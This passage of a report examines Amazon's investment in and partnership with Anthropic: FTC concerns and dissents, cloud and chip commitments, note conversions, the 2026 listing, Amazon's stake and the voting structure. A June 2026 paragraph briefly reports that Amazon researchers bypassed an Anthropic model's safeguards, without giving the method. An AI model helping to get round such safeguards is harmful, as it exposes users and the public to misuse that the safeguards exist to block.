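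Switching cloud providers can be slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Anthropic also used Google's chips, so it could shift some work more easily than a company with a single supplier. Replacing all of its AWS computing at once would have been much harder while every large cloud provider was short of chips.

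FTC staff were also concerned about what cloud companies could learn from their partners. Amazon offered its own Titan models alongside Claude on Bedrock, and the operator of such a service can see which models customers choose and how much they use them. Amazon's work with Anthropic on future Trainium chips also gave it early knowledge of a leading developer's needs.

The cloud companies in the more striking examples are unnamed, and each could be Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One could see customer numbers and weekly revenue trends for its partner's own service, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive.

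Such information would help Amazon even if Amazon never influenced a decision at Anthropic, because a competitor that knows which of Anthropic's products are selling can plan its own accordingly. The partnerships also benefited the developers, which received discounted computing, technical support and access to business customers.

### The commissioners' objections

Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report but dissented from its fifth section, where staff discussed possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to prevent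 large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken potential competitors.

Holyoak (2025) shared his concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She thought the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether agreements between such companies contained terms restricting free speech.

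Their objection is fair when applied to the predictions. Staff had heard only from the five companies and acknowledged that they would need evidence from others in the market to judge the effect on competition. But the fifth section also contains facts that do not depend on any forecast, including the five-year term of Anthropic's commitment to AWS and the limits of Amazon's Neuron software.

### After the inquiries

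Neither regulator appears to have brought a case over Amazon's partnership since. The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in September 2026, but over potential harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

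An episode in June 2026 bears more directly on Amazon's influence over safety. Around the time the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Amazon shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards, sources told Axios. Anthropic officials replied that the method was relatively simple, would work on other companies' models and revealed no flaw in the safety systems of its public model, Claude Fable 5. Amazon said that governments often sought its advice on security risks and that it did not disclose those discussions. Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

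If these accounts are right, Amazon may have affected which models Anthropic could offer, though the accounts do not establish how much weight the government gave Amazon's report. Any such influence would have come from Amazon's standing with the government as a large cloud provider, which it would have had without investing in Anthropic. The episode also fits poorly with the fear that an investor would push for hasty releases, because Amazon raised a safety concern about a product it helped to sell.

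Anthropic acknowledged the wider problem in the prospectus for its share listing that November. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warned that cloud providers might put their own computing needs first, or use what they learned about Anthropic to compete with it. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon had done either.

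Khan, who had left the FTC by then, said that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Her claim is narrower than saying that Amazon controls Anthropic. Amazon has a conflict of interest because it profits from Claude while selling competing models, whether or not it has any say in Anthropic's decisions.

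## Chips, cloud spending and the value of the notes, late 2024 to November 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic planned to train Claude on Amazon's chips. The plan became more definite in November 2024, when Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion through convertible notes and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner as well as its primary cloud provider.

Anthropic also described its part in chip design more precisely than it had in 2023, saying its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium. They were writing kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out its calculations, and contributing to Amazon's Neuron software. This work probably made Trainium more efficient for Claude. But kernels written for Trainium are of little use on Google's or Nvidia's hardware, so the work also made it harder for Anthropic to leave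 AWS.

### Trainium, Project Rainier and other companies' chips

Amazon built Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium chips spanning several American data centres, for Anthropic to train and run Claude on. It started the cluster up in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Webull, an online broker, later put the total at more than 1 million. These figures show that Anthropic used Trainium on a large scale, but not how much of Claude's training ran on it. Amazon's annual accounts for 2025 mention only a commercial arrangement that "includes the use of AWS chips".

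In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure much more capacity, up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, to train and run its models. AI companies describe the size of their data centres in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of the capacity depended on chips that Amazon had yet to produce.

Amazon had hoped that Anthropic's example would bring other developers to Trainium, and by then it had a second large customer in OpenAI, which had committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity starting in 2027. But Amazon had also invested in OpenAI, so the commitment is not clear evidence that OpenAI chose the chips for their price or performance alone.

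Anthropic kept buying from Amazon's competitors. It leased more than 300,000 Nvidia chips through SpaceX for roughly $1.25 billion a month, according to Cbonds, a financial data company. It also agreed to pay Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and to pay Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033.

Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, put Anthropic's computing deals at more than $750 billion, with more going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon. Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS is less than 15% of that total. These commitments are for future years, so AWS could still have supplied most of Anthropic's computing up to 2026. But the 2023 agreement's description of AWS as Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider is no longer a good guide to where the money will go.

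### The commitment to AWS

According to FTC staff, Anthropic's original commitment was $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) put the 2026 agreement at more than $100 billion over a decade. Anthropic's prospectus gives a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, about 14 times as much per year as the original commitment. Anthropic must pay AWS that minimum "regardless of actual usage".

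The commitment matters less to Amazon than its size suggests. In *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, Liverance (2026) calculated that, at about $11 billion a year, it equals 6% of AWS's current annual sales rate. Anthropic promised Google slightly more over a shorter period, at least $121.3 billion through July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year.

Anthropic originally committed to spend as much on AWS as Amazon invested in Anthropic. By 2026, the commitment was about six times the $18 billion Amazon had invested in total. Most of what Anthropic pays AWS will therefore have to come from customers or other investors.

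Amazon also changed how it supplied new money. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock, half in Anthropic's Series G round and half in Series H. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), another $15 billion remained available under a financing facility. In 2023 Amazon had been free to decide whether to invest the rest of the $4 billion, but the new facility depends on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) shows that these are measured in units of computing capacity, and that Anthropic blacked out the quantities in the contracts filed with the prospectus.

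### Sales through the cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the share was about 44%, down from 48% in the same period of 2025.

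The growth supports Selipsky and Jassy's 2023 argument that companies would want to use AI models where they already kept their data. The marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue. The published percentages do not separate Amazon's share from those of the other two cloud companies.

The fees Anthropic pays the cloud companies and other sales partners for this access rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic also acknowledged that the arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", the kind of information that had concerned FTC staff.

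### From loans to stock

Amazon invested a total of $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes. It had invested $5.3 billion by the end of 2024, according to Amazon's *NOTES TO CONSOLIDATED FINANCIAL STATEMENTS* for 2025, then added $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth. The 2024 total included the original $4 billion, so Amazon paid the second $4 billion, promised in November 2024, in three roughly equal parts.

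Amazon converted portions of the notes into non-voting preferred stock in the first and third quarters of 2025 and again in early 2026, well before Anthropic's listing. Each conversion increased Amazon's reported profit. Under accounting rules, while Amazon holds a note, it records any rise in the note's value in a separate part of its accounts, outside profit. When the note converts, the accumulated gain moves into profit, and later increases in the price of the new stock count towards profit too.

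In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic, with $2.3 billion from a conversion and $7.2 billion from a higher valuation of the preferred stock it already held. In the first quarter of 2026, the two kinds of gain came to $4.5 billion and $12.3 billion, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Together they were more than two fifths of Amazon's pre-tax income, though Amazon had not sold any of its Anthropic stock.

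Anthropic treats the notes as a debt and records them at their current value, so a rise in its own worth appears in its accounts as a loss. In the first nine months of 2026 the resulting charge was $94.3 billion. This accounting is why Anthropic could report a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year even though, as *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out, its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion.

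On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noticed the gap in *Adding it Up* by comparing the companies' filings. Some difference is normal because Anthropic's valuation takes account of its own credit risk, but neither company explained a gap this large.

### Which note converted at which price

*Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gave two conversion prices for the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024, roughly $2.09 and $5.05 a share depending on the year, but did not match either price to a particular note. Both prices are adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026.

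The totals in Anthropic's final prospectus narrow down the possibilities. Just before the listing Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, which could convert into 1,840,444,962 shares, or one share for about $3.37 on average, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If those are the only two prices, just one division of the $6.2 billion produces that many shares:

- $2.2 billion ÷ $2.09 = about 1.05 billion shares
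- $4.0 billion ÷ $5.05 = about 0.79 billion shares

The $4.0 billion matches the notes Amazon agreed to buy in November 2024. The $2.2 billion would then be the part of the original $4 billion left after $1.8 billion had converted into preferred stock.

Forge's two share prices for Anthropic's March 2025 round fit this reading. The lower price, $20.93, is $2.09 after the split, and Amazon converted some of its notes that same quarter. The higher price, $56.09, is $5.05 after the split and a 10% discount, so the later notes probably carried that discount.

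However, $2.09 is too high to have been the conversion price for all of the original $4 billion. After the listing, Amazon owned about 1.64 billion shares from preferred stock, including some it had bought with its $10 billion in 2026. Series H shares cost $58.90 after the split, so $5 billion bought about 85 million. Series G had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, compared with $965 billion in Series H. If the number of shares was similar in both rounds, Series G cost about $23 a share and Amazon's other $5 billion bought about 215 million. That leaves roughly 1.34 billion shares from the $1.8 billion of notes converted earlier, an average of about $1.34 each.

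The most likely explanation is that the September 2023 note had a lower conversion price than the March 2024 note. If all $1.25 billion of the 2023 note converted before the listing, along with $550 million of the 2024 note at $2.09 a share, the 2023 note's conversion price was about $1.16. That is close to the split-adjusted $1.12 a share that investors paid in May 2023.

On this reading, the March 2024 note converted at $20.93 a share before the split, when other investors were paying about $30. Amazon would have received a discount of about 30% on its $2.75 billion investment, which would help explain why it used its right to invest. But the conversion price is an estimate from share counts, and the public documents do not confirm it because Anthropic withheld several conversion prices from the contracts it filed.

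The same estimates separate the original deal from Amazon's later investments. They include all the shares Amazon could receive from its remaining notes, valued at the listing price of $83.

| Amazon's investment | Amount | Estimated shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of September 2023 and March 2024 | $4 billion | 2.39 billion | $198 billion |
| Notes agreed in November 2024 | $4 billion | 0.79 billion | $66 billion |
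| Preferred stock bought in 2026 | $10 billion | 0.30 billion | $25 billion |
| Total | $18 billion | 3.48 billion | $289 billion |

The first $4 billion was less than a quarter of the money but accounts for about two thirds of the value. The total is more certain than the figures in the individual rows, because the prospectus gives the number of shares Amazon would own if every note converted. How the total is split between the investments depends on the estimated Series G price.

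### The listing and the 12% cap

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Amazon's preferred stock became common stock, and some of its notes converted into another 292.8 million shares. Amazon then owned 1,936,452,353 shares, or 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion. Liverance gave figures of 14.7% and $159 billion, from a filing Anthropic made before it enlarged the sale.

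Most of the notes did not convert. Amazon cannot convert notes if doing so would take its stake above 12%, unless it waives this cap, and it chose not to. Notes that would have produced 1.55 billion more shares, worth about $128 billion at the listing price, remained debt. If they had also converted, Amazon would have owned 23.6% of Anthropic.

Amazon's 14.6% stake is consistent with the 12% cap because the two percentages use different share counts. The stake is a percentage of the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the listing. According to 董, in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, the cap applies to a "partially diluted" count, which also includes some shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, that count was about 16.1 billion (1.936 billion ÷ 0.12).

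The remaining notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, which happens when Anthropic issues more shares or Amazon sells some of its Anthropic shares. For Amazon to convert everything without selling, Anthropic's share count would have to reach about 29 billion, 80% more than at the listing. Unless Amazon waives the cap, it will probably have to sell shares or remain a large creditor for years. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted when they mature.

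Amazon gives up little by staying a creditor while the share price is high, because the notes still gain value with the shares. The remaining notes also provide some protection if the price collapses, because they convert at the lowest of the original conversion price, the listing price and a ten-day average of the market price. Amazon would therefore receive more shares if the market price fell below its original conversion price. With the stock at $83, the price would have to fall by well over 90% for that to happen.

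Headlines also gave different totals for Anthropic's value because they used different share counts. At $83 each, the 13.2 billion shares outstanding are worth $1.1 trillion. The more widely reported $1.5 trillion is based on about 18.1 billion shares, which include staff options, unvested stock awards and the shares Amazon could receive by converting its remaining notes. Amazon's full claim of 3.48 billion shares is about 19% of that larger count. The 23.6% figure is higher because it is based on the shares outstanding plus Amazon's potential shares, without other holders' potential shares.

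### Who votes

Amazon's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public but no vote, except where the law requires one. When Amazon sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share with one vote.

A single Class F share gives a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share carries no claim on Anthropic's value. Even if Amazon sold its whole stake to buyers who voted together, they could not outvote the founders' company on those matters.

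In board elections, the founders' company votes only on the minority of directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive a different class of stock, which lets them vote only on certain matters.

Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share and can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. He expects the Trust to take charge only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the Trust has less power than its board majority suggests, but it is the founders and employees, not Amazon, who can override it.

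Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic's prospectus identifies principal holders and related persons by their voting stock. Amazon has no votes, so it falls outside the sections meant to show investors who has close ties to Anthropic, even though it owns more than a seventh of the company.
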